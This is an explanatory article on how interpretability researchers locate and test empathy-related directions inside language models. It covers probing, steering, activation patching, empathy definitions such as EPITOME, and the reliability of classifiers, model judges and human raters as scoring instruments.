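# Locating empathy in the layers of a language model and testing what is found

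## What it means to locate empathy inside a language model

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by examining the numbers inside it. In a small part of this work, they search a language model's internal numbers for a pattern that accompanies empathic replies, find the layers where it appears, and test whether it helps produce those replies. Most of these studies have come out since November 2025. They mostly use open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because anyone can download them and inspect every step of their computation.

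In a fictional example, a user tells a language model that their dog died this morning after fourteen years and that they don't know what to do with his things. The model replies that it is sorry and that the house must feel very quiet, and asks what he was like. A researcher who has examined the model then claims that a pattern at layer 15 explains the kindness. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) used a similar message as a test prompt to study Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The layer number comes from *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which shifted the empathy scores of three open models by intervening at that layer.

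The claim concerns empathy expressed in text. These experiments provide no evidence about whether a model feels anything for the user. Sofroniew and colleagues found that internal representations of emotion concepts influence what Claude writes, but they state that this does not imply subjective experience.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that several of the empathy studies use, has 4,096 numbers in each list and 32 layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, so the list for "died" can reflect that the sentence is about a dog. The feed-forward block then processes each token's list separately.

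Both blocks add their result to the list and leave what was there in place. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write the update as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + \mathrm{attn}(x^{l}) + \mathrm{ffn}\big(x^{l} + \mathrm{attn}(x^{l})\big)$$

Here $x^{l}$ is the list as it enters layer $l$. Researchers call this running list the residual stream and its value for one token at one layer an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and runs again. The word "sorry" is therefore computed from the activation at the token just before it, and anything the model has computed about the dog at earlier tokens has to reach that token through attention.

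A message of fifty tokens produces about 6.5 million of these numbers (50 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 numbers), and the "pattern at layer 15" is a pattern in one thirty-second of them. Ha and colleagues count layers from zero, so layer 15 is the sixteenth of 32.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so what an early layer writes there stays unless a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) point to this property in *Encoded Early, Used Late* when they warn against inferring a function from the mere presence of information.

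### Why researchers look for a direction

The obvious way to look for kindness would be to find one position in the list, one "neuron", whose value goes up when the reply is kind. This seldom works, because a single position usually responds to many unrelated things. A toy case makes the alternative easier to see. Suppose activations had three numbers instead of 4,096, and suppose kindness corresponded to the direction $d = (1, 2, -1)$. To measure how strongly kindness is present in an activation $h$, a researcher computes its projection:

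$$\frac{h \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

The activation (2, 5, 1) has a projection on kindness of (2 + 10 − 1)/√6, or about 4.5. For (1, 3, 2) the projection is about 2.0, so the first activation has more kindness in it. Suppose the direction for animals is (2, −1, 0). Both concepts use the first two positions, and neither position by itself indicates either concept. But the two directions are perpendicular, so adding the animal direction to an activation doesn't change its projection on kindness. For example, adding it to (2, 5, 1) gives (4, 4, 1), whose projection on kindness is still about 4.5.

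A list of three numbers has room for only three mutually perpendicular directions. If each direction represents a concept, a fourth must overlap with at least one of the others, and whenever the fourth concept is present it slightly shifts the projection onto any direction it overlaps. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) set out the superposition hypothesis in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, an explainer from Google. According to this hypothesis, models often need to represent more concepts than they have neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe the solution as nearly perpendicular directions. A list of several thousand numbers has room for far more of these than it has positions, though they overlap slightly. Emotion shows some sign of such spreading too, since Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, found that the emotion categories they tested in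 a 3-billion-parameter model were spread over many positions.

A direction that a researcher labels "kindness" may overlap with directions for sadness, politeness or talk of pets. If it does, the dog message's projection onto it rises partly because of that overlap.

In this literature, a feature is a pattern of activation that stands for one concept. It can be a direction like the one above or a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Either way, the researcher assumes the concept lies along a line, which may not be true of every concept. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a record of a character's emotion that would persist while the character talked about something else. They found no convincing direction for it and suspect that, if the record exists, the model stores it in some other form.

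### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that a pattern at layer 15 explains a model's kindness involves at least four claims, and each needs its own evidence. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, separates three of them for empathy: whether a concept is decodable, whether changing it moves an automated score, and whether people perceive the change. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, address the hardest, whether the model's own computation depends on the feature.

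Kindness is decodable at layer 15 if someone could use the layer-15 activations alone to tell kind replies from cold ones better than by guessing. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, on activations from labeled examples and tests it on examples held out of training. The probe should also beat a classifier that sees only the words, since otherwise it may only be detecting words like "sorry". Passing both tests establishes that the layer-15 activations contain the information, but not whether that information affects what the model does.

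Handwriting on an envelope is a decodable signal of this sort. An observer could often guess from it whether a child or an adult wrote the address. The sorting machine uses only the postal code, so the letter reaches the same house whoever wrote it. The handwriting stays legible because no step of the journey removes it.

Okamoto and Sarti measured a gap like this in an 80-layer model. They looked for the layers where the model represented its conversation partner's expertise, which the partner never stated. A probe was most accurate at layer 8, at 79% compared with 25% for guessing. But when they transferred the expertise difference from one conversation to another at that layer, a readout at the last layer moved by only about 1% of the full amount, compared with more than 90% for transfers at layer 40 or later. They tested one model on 28 synthetic conversations, and the readout was itself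 a probe, so the exact layers deserve little weight. Other work supports the general point that what a probe can read may differ from what a model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found the reverse gap in a vision model that counts objects, where activations that a probe reads poorly still drive the answer. Studying the probe more closely can't settle which features the model uses, because *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that the features most aligned with a truth probe need not be the ones the model uses.

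Showing use takes an intervention, and Che and Li argue that the intervention should stay within values the feature takes on ordinary inputs. Their method compares pairs of inputs. Applied to the dog, $c_1$ would be the message about his death and $c_0$ a matched message with no loss in it, say a question about where to store a dog's things over the summer. Write $z_1$ and $z_0$ for the values the feature naturally takes on each, and $Y(c, z)$ for the kindness of the reply to message $c$ when the researcher sets the feature to $z$. Averaged over many pairs, the two quantities of interest are

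$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{Y(c_0, z_1) - Y(c_0, z_0)}{Y(c_1, z_1) - Y(c_0, z_0)}, \qquad \rho_{\text{remove}} = \frac{Y(c_1, z_1) - Y(c_1, z_0)}{Y(c_1, z_1) - Y(c_0, z_0)}$$

Suppose the reply about the death scores 1.8 for kindness and the reply about storage scores 0.4, a natural gap of 1.4. If installing the "death" value in the storage message raises its reply's score from 0.4 to 0.6, installation reproduces 14% of the gap. If putting the "storage" value into the death message lowers its reply's score from 1.8 to 1.1, removal eliminates half of the gap. The model would depend on the feature for a good part of its kindness, but the feature alone would produce very little.

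Removing a feature can also understate how much the model relies on it, because the removal changes nothing when other parts of the network carry the same information. Che and Li therefore add a rescue test. They disturb the network at an earlier layer so that the behavior changes, restore only the feature at a later layer, and measure how much of the behavior returns. They take the larger of the removal and rescue figures as the measure of how strongly the model uses the feature. Their experiments concern grammar and whether a model declines questions about unfamiliar names, so the dog example only illustrates the method.

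The usual way to change a model's empathy score is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes. The multiple is the strength, α. The researcher then scores the replies, and if a higher strength gives a higher empathy score, the direction controls the score. But the model may never rely on that direction when it isn't being steered. Che and Li observed something close to this with a feature that other researchers had linked to declining to answer. Setting the feature at one token to a high value within its natural range changed the share of declined questions by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the noise. Setting it to a value beyond any seen in the unedited runs raised the share by 12 points. Evidence of control should therefore include the range of values the feature normally takes and a demonstration that the scorer can detect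 differences in empathy.

Empathy scores don't establish whether people notice a change, because they usually come from a classifier or another language model. Ha and colleagues treat their scores as a learned stand-in for human annotation and make no claim about perceived support. To show that readers perceive a change, a researcher needs people who rate steered and unsteered replies without knowing which is which, agree with one another reasonably well, and can pick out a difference already known to be there. Jisun's six volunteers could not pick out the known difference, so it remains unclear whether readers perceive a change in those replies. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) report in *From Passive to Persuasive* that three annotators rated steered replies higher than unsteered ones.

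### Which layer "has" the empathy

Even a researcher who is careful about the four claims can mean three things by "the layer where empathy is".

Locating empathy in a language model can mean finding the layer where a probe detects it best. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, trained a probe at five depths in each of three models and got the best result at layer 8, 12 or 16, depending on the model. The best layer may be only slightly better than many others. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), which covers three models and three concepts other than empathy, the probe's AUROC (the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing) varies by at most 0.04 from three-eighths of the depth upward. In a 32-layer model, that range runs from layer 12 to the top, and I expect the best layer within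 it to shift with small changes in the data.

Locating empathy can also mean finding the layer where steering works best, which is how Ha and colleagues arrived at layer 15. They tried every fourth layer and found that at layer 15 a moderate push along each of their three empathy directions raised the matching score in all three models. They did not try layers 14 or 16, and neighboring layers may well work about as well. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) steers five adjacent layers at once because the effect is spread across them.

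The best layer for steering may differ from the best layer for reading, and either can come first. For expertise, Okamoto and Sarti's probe peaked long before the information took effect. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, found the opposite order for emotion in a 28-layer model, where steering peaked at layer 20 and the probe at layer 27. They attribute this to the next word being already settled by the last layers, where the emotion is easy to read but it is too late to change it.

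In the remaining sense, locating empathy means finding the layer where activation patching changes the output most. The researcher runs the model on two versions of a text, copies an activation from one run into the other at a single layer and token, and records how far the output shifts. Chebrolu and colleagues used a fast approximation of this method on short prompts where a sympathetic next word ("devastating") competes with a callous one ("fine"). They identified layer 2 for emotional support and layer 3 for emotional disclosure. They measured only the choice of a single word, which is much narrower than the warmth of a whole reply.

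Four of these studies used Llama-3.1-8B or a model derived from it, so their layer numbers can be compared. The patching study identified layers 2 and 3, and the steering study identified layer 15. Cadile's probe performs best at layers 8 and 12, which tie. Jisun's probe for the emotional side of empathy peaks at layer 10, or at layer 5 after a correction for surface wording, and the probe for understanding peaks at layer 16. These results don't contradict one another, because the studies used different methods, texts and definitions of empathy.

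Naming a layer also doesn't fully specify a location, since every token has its own activation there. Sofroniew and colleagues read the activations at the colon just before the reply begins, and found that the emotion the model represents there predicts the reply's tone better than the emotion it represents at the end of the user's message. Ha and colleagues built their directions from the last token of finished replies and added them at each new token as the model wrote. For the reply about the dog, their evidence supports a narrower claim than the researcher's: adding a certain direction at layer 15 while the model writes tends to raise a classifier's score for the reply's emotional warmth.

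## Defining empathy and checking that it can be scored

The search for an empathy pattern starts with text already labeled as empathic or unempathic, and those labels limit what the search can find. The reply about the dog shows a good deal of empathy under one definition but can't show any under another, because the user gave the model no task it could drop to help. Under a third definition, the label applies to the user's message (perhaps "sad" or "devastated"), and the reply is considered only later.

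### EPITOME's three mechanisms

Jisun uses EPITOME, as do Ha and colleagues. It is a scheme for scoring empathy in online peer support, where one person (the "seeker") posts about a problem and another replies. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from scales for face-to-face therapy. Raters score each reply 0, 1 or 2 on each of three mechanisms. Emotional Reactions (ER) covers warmth, compassion and concern. Interpretations (IP) covers showing that the replier understands what the seeker feels or is going through. Explorations (EX) covers questions about feelings or experiences that the seeker left unstated. The example replies below all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack."

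| Mechanism | Scores 1 (weak) | Scores 2 (strong) |
|---|---|---|
| ER | Everything will be fine | I feel really sad for you |
| IP | I understand how you feel | This must be terrifying |
| EX | What happened? | Are you feeling alone right now? |

The difference between a 1 and a 2 is mostly specificity, since strong replies name a feeling and weak ones only allude to it. A reply that offers only advice ("Try talking to friends") scores 0 on all three, however useful the advice. The reply about the dog would probably get 2 for ER ("I'm sorry"), 2 for IP (the house must feel very quiet) and 1 for EX, because the question about what he was like invites the user to talk but doesn't name a feeling.

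Psychologists distinguish affective empathy, an emotional response to another person's feelings, from cognitive empathy, an understanding of those feelings. Sharma and colleagues class ER as emotional and IP and EX as cognitive. Jisun leaves out EX and renames IP "Recognition" and ER "Resonance".

### Empathy in action

Cadile defines empathy as a willingness to turn away from a requested goal to address someone's need, even if the goal then goes unmet. The definition comes from the Empathy-in-Action benchmark, which has five game scenarios called Food Delivery, The Listener, The Maze, The Protector and The Duel. In The Protector, for example, the model's goal is to collect coins, and it comes across someone being harassed. A response scores 0 if it is non-empathic, 1 if moderately empathic and 2 if fully empathic.

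EPITOME and this benchmark can rank the same two responses in opposite orders. A model that expresses deep sorrow for the victim but goes on collecting coins would score well on ER and badly on this benchmark, and the scores would be reversed for a model that stops collecting coins and steps in without a kind word. Empathy in action also fits poorly into the division between cognitive and affective empathy. The model has to recognize the need, which is cognitive, but its score depends on the priority it then gives to that need.

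### Emotion categories

Bollepally and colleagues took their labels from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 crowdsourced conversations, each built around one of 32 emotions. They used ten of these emotions, including angry, furious, lonely, grateful and hopeful, with 400 short descriptions of situations for each. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" is labeled angry.

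These labels describe the person who needs a response and don't rate how kind any response was, so a probe trained on them finds where a model represents the user's emotion. Bollepally and colleagues treat that as the cognitive half of empathy and generating an appropriate response as the affective half. They study the response by measuring how close its activations are to the direction for the user's emotion. By that measure, a calm, understanding answer to a furious person counts as poorly aligned, although it could earn a 2 on EPITOME's IP.

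### The same two words in other studies

Papers define "cognitive" and "affective" empathy differently, so findings under one label may not carry over from one paper to another. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) includes guidance, informativeness, relevance and safety in its cognitive score. Its affective score includes "understanding", meaning how accurately a reply reflects the user's emotional experience. EPITOME has nearly the same category, IP, but counts it as cognitive.

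Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave language models psychological tests designed for people. On a test of emotional understanding, GPT-4o scored 0.80, compared with 0.71 for psychology students. On the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, where respondents report their own feelings, it scored 14, while psychology undergraduates scored about 44. They concluded that models are strong on cognitive empathy and weak on affective empathy.

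The results look almost reversed under EPITOME, because replies from much smaller models score high on ER and erratically on IP. Both results can be true because respondents to the questionnaire describe their own emotional lives, while ER depends only on the words of a reply to someone else. A model could write very sympathetic replies and still say it has no feelings when asked.

### Building contrast text

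To turn a definition into a direction, researchers collect one group of texts high in empathy and one group low in it, and compare the activations the two groups produce. The comparison picks up everything that differs between the groups on average. If the contributions simply add up, the difference between the group averages is

$$\bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}} = \Delta_{\text{empathy}} + \Delta_{\text{topic}} + \Delta_{\text{length}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}} + \dots$$

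A property's contribution to the direction cancels only when the two groups match on it. If the empathic replies average forty words and the others ten, the direction partly measures length.

When the high- and low-empathy groups answer different posts, differences in topic can be mistaken for differences in empathy. Ha and colleagues compare 100 replies labeled at least 1 with 100 labeled 0, without pairing them by post. If people reply more warmly to posts about bereavement than to questions about medication, the high group will contain more replies to bereavement posts. Jisun avoids borderline cases by comparing only level 2 with level 0, but the model still processes the seeker's post before the reply, so the activation at the end reflects both. Jisun corrects for surface wording, which reduces this confound, and acknowledges that some of it remains.

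The cut at "at least 1" also makes "high" mean different things across mechanisms. In EPITOME's public Reddit data, 899 replies have weak ER and 148 have strong ER, so about 86% of a randomly drawn high-ER group would be weak replies such as "Everything will be fine". For IP, 115 replies are weak and 1,321 are strong, so 92% of the high group would be strong. A difference between an ER direction and an IP direction may therefore partly reflect a difference in intensity.

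Cadile had language models write the contrast text. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo took turns producing 50 pairs of responses to the five scenarios. Both responses in a pair concern the same situation, which solves the topic problem. The system prompt for the empathic response describes an assistant that "deeply values human wellbeing and emotional connection". The prompt for the other describes a "task-focused" assistant that treats everything in the scenario as "variables to be optimized". This second prompt removes empathy but also adds a strategic outlook and its vocabulary, so a direction built from these pairs could measure warmth, the absence of optimizing talk, or a mixture.

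Cadile tested for leakage through words by removing 41 empathy-related words, such as "compassion", from the test texts, with about 13 or 14 replacements per pair. The probe in the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3 still separated the two halves of the pairs perfectly. But the list contained empathy words, so most of the language of objectives and efficiency would remain in the other half of each pair. There were also only 15 test pairs, and they presumably shared their scenarios with the 35 training pairs.

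Cadile suspected a similar problem because the projections of 12 Phi-3 responses were all negative, between −10 and −24, with the empathic responses only less negative than the others. Cadile suggested that the probe measures an absence of task focus. The negative sign is weak evidence for this, because a raw projection has no natural zero point and all of a model's activations may share an offset along the direction. The wording of the system prompts is better evidence.

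For emotion categories, Bollepally and colleagues measured how well the wording alone predicts the label. Their best probe identified the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of the held-out descriptions, and a classifier that saw only weighted word counts managed 54.6%. Since guessing gives 10%, word counts alone account for 44.6 of the probe's 53.6 points above chance. That isn't surprising, because the descriptions include phrases like "I'm so thankful" for gratitude and "all alone" for loneliness. The remaining nine points are the better estimate of what the activations add.

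### Three kinds of scoring instrument

A study also needs a way to score a model's replies, and most use a classifier, a language-model judge, human raters or some combination of these.

The EPITOME classifier consists of two copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, one processing the seeker's post and the other the reply. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate version for each mechanism on labels from eight crowdworkers. On Reddit posts it assigned the right level 79% of the time for ER, 84% for IP and 93% for EX. The EX figure is less impressive than it looks, because 84% of the Reddit replies have an EX of 0. The classifier also makes systematic errors, such as sometimes giving strong IP to "You are not alone", a stock phrase that appears in one of the model replies Jisun prints as examples.

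Language-model judges receive a rubric and return a rating. Jisun asked GPT-4o and a model from the Chinese company Moonshot to rate cognitive and affective empathy separately from 1 to 7. Ha and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the original EPITOME instructions. Judges can follow a new definition without any training, but their ratings also depend on features unrelated to it, such as length. In one of Jisun's experiments, GPT-4o's cognitive rating rose by 0.0067 points per additional word, or about 0.2 points for thirty extra words. The classifier is largely unaffected by length because Jisun's version cuts off its input after 64 tokens, so any understanding that a reply expresses after that point can't affect its score.

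Human raters need checking as well.

### Jisun's positive control

A positive control tests whether an instrument can detect a difference already known to exist. Jisun ran one before interpreting any steering results. Three open models answered 40 emotional prompts from a collection of emotional-support conversations and 40 neutral, factual questions. Replies to people in distress should show more empathy than replies to factual questions, so a working instrument should separate the two groups.

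Jisun reports the separation as Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

$$d = \frac{\bar s_{\text{emotional}} - \bar s_{\text{neutral}}}{s_{\text{spread}}}$$

If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 3.1 means that a random reply from the emotional group outscores a random neutral one about 99% of the time. For a d of 0.62 this falls to about 67%, and for a d of 0 it is 50%. Krippendorff's coefficient measures agreement between the two judges. It is 1 when they agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

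| | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9b | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ER, classifier (d) | 3.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| IP, classifier (d) | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Cognitive empathy, GPT-4o (d) | 2.65 | 2.68 | 3.25 |
| Cognitive empathy, Moonshot judge (d) | −0.06 | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Agreement between judges, cognitive | 0.24 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

The judges' values of d come from a smaller comparison with only 10 neutral prompts. On affective empathy, all the instruments separated the groups clearly, with every d at least 2.6, and agreement between the two judges ranged from 0.70 to 0.84.

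Since the classifier reads both the prompt and the reply, it might have been detecting distress in the prompt. Jisun replaced every prompt with the same placeholder and scored the replies again. The ER values hardly changed (3.6, 4.5 and 3.1), so the difference comes from the replies. The control doesn't establish that this difference is empathy, because replies to upset people also contain more emotional language of every kind, and an instrument that measured only emotional language would also pass this control.

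The cognitive results are much harder to interpret. For Qwen, GPT-4o's scores showed a very large difference in understanding and the classifier's showed none. Perhaps GPT-4o scored any reply with a warm tone as understanding, or perhaps the classifier missed real understanding. The Moonshot judge may have rated a good factual answer as showing deep understanding, which in a sense it does. The control shows that the instruments give conflicting scores for cognitive empathy, but not which scores are right.

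The control also gives a reference value that Jisun calls the natural gap, the difference in average score between replies to emotional prompts and replies to neutral ones. For ER, scored from 0 to 2, the gap is 1.39 points in Llama, 1.29 in Gemma and 1.10 in Qwen. A 0.2-point increase in ER from steering would be 14% of the gap in Llama and 18% in Qwen. For IP in Gemma, the natural gap is only 0.21 points.

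### Why a flat result can show nothing

Emotional and neutral prompts differ enormously, while steering usually only turns one sympathetic reply into a slightly different one. A scoring method can therefore separate emotional from neutral prompts reliably and still fail to detect the effect of steering.

Jisun therefore wrote 16 pairs of replies to emotional prompts. Both replies in a pair open and close with the same warm sentences, but in the middle one names the seeker's particular experience and the other gives a generic acknowledgment. The classifier should score the specific reply higher on IP and both about the same on ER. The ER scores were similar, with a gap of −0.09. But the IP scores differed by only 0.12 on average, with 11 of 16 pairs in the expected order, which could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

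The test used only sixteen pairs, though. The effect was 0.38 relative to the spread of the differences between paired replies, and a test this small would reliably detect only an effect about twice as large. So the classifier may be somewhat sensitive to specific understanding, and Jisun rightly concludes only that nobody has demonstrated it.

There is a good reason to expect the classifier to be coarse. On 617 held-out replies, Jisun's IP classifier never once predicted level 1. Only 23 of those replies really were at level 1, and in the Reddit data as a whole the figure is 115 of 3,081, so a classifier that ignores the middle level loses very little accuracy in training. Jisun's score is the average level implied by the classifier's probabilities for the three levels:

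$$s = 0 \cdot p_0 + 1 \cdot p_1 + 2 \cdot p_2$$

When $p_1$ is always small, the score is close to $2p_2$, or twice the classifier's confidence that the reply contains a strong interpretation. The score can still take any value between 0 and 2, but it may not change when the understanding expressed in a reply goes from vague to moderately specific. The ER classifier does not have this problem and found 73% of the true level-1 replies.

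Jisun's six volunteers did no better on hand-written pairs. On eight pairs in which one reply was deliberately warmer, they chose the warmer reply 23 of the 42 times they expressed a preference. On eight pairs that differed in understanding, they chose the intended reply 21 times out of 47. Both results are close to chance. Either the volunteers were poor judges or the pairs, which all reflected one person's idea of warmth and understanding, were too alike.

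How much a flat result tells a researcher depends on the instrument's sensitivity. Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a direction affects IP and that it doesn't, and uses an instrument that reports a false change 5% of the time. If the instrument detects a real change 90% of the time, a flat result lowers the probability of a real effect from 50% to about 10%. If it detects a real change only 30% of the time, a flat result lowers the probability to about 42%, so the researcher has learned little. For this reason, Jisun calls the effect of adding the IP direction unmeasurable rather than zero.

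Unlike a score that stays the same, a score that changes shows that the instrument can detect a difference, though something other than empathy may have caused it.

### When model judges agree with experts

Despite Jisun's results for cognitive empathy, a larger study found that language models can be good judges of empathy. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, February 2026) compared three communication experts, crowdworkers and three language models on 200 conversations. The raters used four frameworks, including EPITOME, with 21 questions in all. The study measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Pairs of experts had a median kappa of 0.58, and Google's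 Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts at a median of 0.60.

The comparison somewhat favors Gemini because Kumar and colleagues compared experts with one another in pairs but compared Gemini with the median of all three experts. A median is steadier than any single rater, so it is easier to agree with. Gemini's ratings were much closer to the experts' than the crowdworkers' were, but the results don't show that Gemini is as good as an expert.

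Agreement also depended heavily on what the experts were rating. On EPITOME, their median kappa was 0.76 for EX, 0.53 for ER and 0.29 for IP. Raters can easily spot a question mark, but they have to guess more when deciding whether a reply communicates understanding. The low kappa for IP suggests that some of the trouble with Jisun's cognitive scores comes from the concept itself, so a better classifier would not remove it.

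The crowdworkers who labeled EPITOME found strong IP in 50% of the conversations that Kumar and colleagues sampled, while the experts found it in 20%. The EPITOME classifier was trained on the crowdworkers' labels, and Jisun and Ha and colleagues built their IP directions from them. Experts may have given lower scores to many of the "high understanding" examples behind those directions.

Expert ratings are also open to question. One of the four datasets included ratings from the people who received the support. On six of nine questions, the crowdworkers' ratings came closer to the recipients' (a median kappa of 0.33) than the experts' did (0.11). Kumar and colleagues suspect that recipients and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if neither group were perceptive. If that is wrong, the experts are measuring skill in a technique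 that recipients value less than the experts do.

Other studies found that model judges are too generous. For *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to real counseling questions, with five professionals rating each answer. The professionals agreed closely on empathy, with a Krippendorff coefficient of 0.83. Average empathy ranged from 2.72 for online therapists to 4.22 for Llama 3.3 on a five-point scale. So human raters can agree about empathy when they have training and the answers differ a lot, but Jisun's panel had neither condition. Language models rating the same answers consistently overrated those written by models and missed safety problems that the professionals had flagged. Badawi and colleagues, using four model judges and three experts with psychiatric training, also found consistent inflation. Reliability was good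 on guidance and informativeness, but empathy ratings were less precise. They calculated reliability from each model's average over 1,000 conversations, which tests a judge's ability to rank models more than its ability to rate a single reply.

A judge can overrate replies and still be reliable, because if it adds one point to every expert rating, it still ranks all the replies correctly. A steering experiment compares steered with unsteered replies, so a constant bias $b$ cancels out: $(s_1 + b) - (s_0 + b) = s_1 - s_0$. The bias no longer cancels out when ratings approach the top of the scale. Ha and colleagues scored the same unsteered replies with the EPITOME classifier and with GPT-5-mini as the judge. For IP, the classifier's averages were 0.46 for Llama, 0.24 for Mistral and 0.16 for Qwen, while GPT-5-mini's were 1.88, 1.75 and 1.78. Because the scale ends at 2, steering could raise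 GPT-5-mini's averages by no more than a quarter of a point.

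## Finding a direction for empathy at each layer

Once a researcher has one group of texts that score high on empathy and another that score low, finding a direction takes only simple arithmetic. The language model itself doesn't change. The usual procedure has seven steps:

1. Run each text through the model and save the activations at every layer.
2. Pick one token whose activation will stand for the text, or average over several tokens, so that each text has a single activation per layer.
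3. Hold some texts back. Average the activations of the remaining high-empathy texts, and separately those of the remaining low-empathy texts.
4. Subtract the low average from the high average. This difference of means is the direction.
5. Divide the direction by its own length, so that it has length 1.
6. Project the held-out texts onto the direction and measure how well the projections separate the two groups.
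7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 at every layer.

Step 5 doesn't affect how well the direction separates the groups, but it matters for steering because a longer direction changes the activations more at the same strength. Cadile divides by the length, while Ha and colleagues keep the raw difference.

### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Three high-empathy texts have the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 0), and three low-empathy texts have (1, 1), (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so

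$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}} = (4, 1) - (1, 1) = (3, 0)$$

Dividing by the length, 3, gives (1, 0). Projecting onto (1, 0) picks out the first number, so the high texts have projections 3, 4 and 5 and the low texts 1, 0 and 2. The group averages are 4 and 1 and the standard deviation within each group is 1, so Cohen's d is 3. Every high text projects above every low one, so AUROC is 1.

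These figures overstate how well the direction separates high-empathy from low-empathy texts, because the same six texts produced it. Suppose three new high-empathy texts have projections 3, 4 and 5 and three new low-empathy texts have 2, 3 and 4. Then d is only 1. Of the nine pairs of one high-empathy and one low-empathy text, the high-empathy text has the larger projection in six, the smaller in one and an equal one in two. If each tie counts as half, AUROC is 7/9, or 0.78.

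The gap between old and new texts can be much larger in a real model. If activations were pure random noise, spread evenly over $D$ positions, with $n$ texts in each group, the two averages would still differ a little at every position, and the direction would add up all of these chance differences. On the texts that produced it, d would be about $\sqrt{2D/n}$. With Llama's 4,096 positions and 100 texts per group, that is about 9, even though the groups don't differ and d on new texts would be about 0. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so d is less inflated in practice, but only results on held-out texts are good evidence about a direction.

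The subtraction in step 4 is also essential, because activations share a large component whatever the text is about. Bollepally and colleagues averaged the activations for each of their ten emotions and found the ten averages almost the same, with cosines above 0.99 across the layers. (The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.) With ten categories there is no single "low" group, so they subtracted the average over all the texts from each emotion's average.

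Subtraction removes the common component from the direction but not from the activations, so each text's projection still contains an offset. This offset may explain why all of Cadile's projections in Phi-3 were negative. Subtracting the overall average from each activation before projecting would remove the offset without changing d or AUROC.

### Averages and trained probes

A difference of means is the simplest kind of probe. The main alternative is to train a classifier, usually logistic regression, which adjusts one weight per position to best predict the labels. Unlike a difference of means, a trained classifier can learn to discount variation unrelated to the label. With a difference of means, a position whose mean differs between the groups by 3 gets a large weight even if it varies within each group by 30.

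Bollepally and colleagues got much better results from a trained probe than from averages. The probe labeled 63.6% of held-out descriptions correctly. At the same layer, assigning each description to the emotion with the nearest average activation was right only 52.1% of the time, below the 54.6% they got from word counts alone. But they used averages to build the emotion directions for their later analysis of replies. The 63.6% therefore shows what a trained classifier can extract from the layer, but is little evidence of the quality of those directions.

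### Which token to read

The choice in step 2 varies a lot across studies.

| Study | Text that the model processes | Activation that represents it |
|---|---|---|
| Jisun, main direction | Exchanges from the EPITOME data | Last token, before the model writes anything |
| Ha and colleagues | Posts and replies from the EPITOME data | Last token of the reply |
| Cadile | Responses by Claude and GPT-4 Turbo | Average over tokens |
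| Bollepally and colleagues | Short descriptions of situations | Average over tokens |
| Jisun, second direction | The model's own replies | Average over up to 50 reply tokens |

The last token is useful because the model has already processed everything before it, but its activation also reflects which token it is. This could be a problem for the Explorations direction of Ha and colleagues. Replies that ask a question will often end in a question mark and other replies in a period, so the difference between the groups may partly reflect punctuation. Ha and colleagues warn that response style may confound their results, especially for Explorations.

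Averaging over the text avoids depending on one token, but it brings in more information about individual words. At the embedding level, before the first layer, a token's activation depends only on the token itself, so the average roughly reflects which words the text contains. Consistent with this, Bollepally and colleagues found that a probe on averaged embeddings scored 54.5%, almost exactly the same as word counts.

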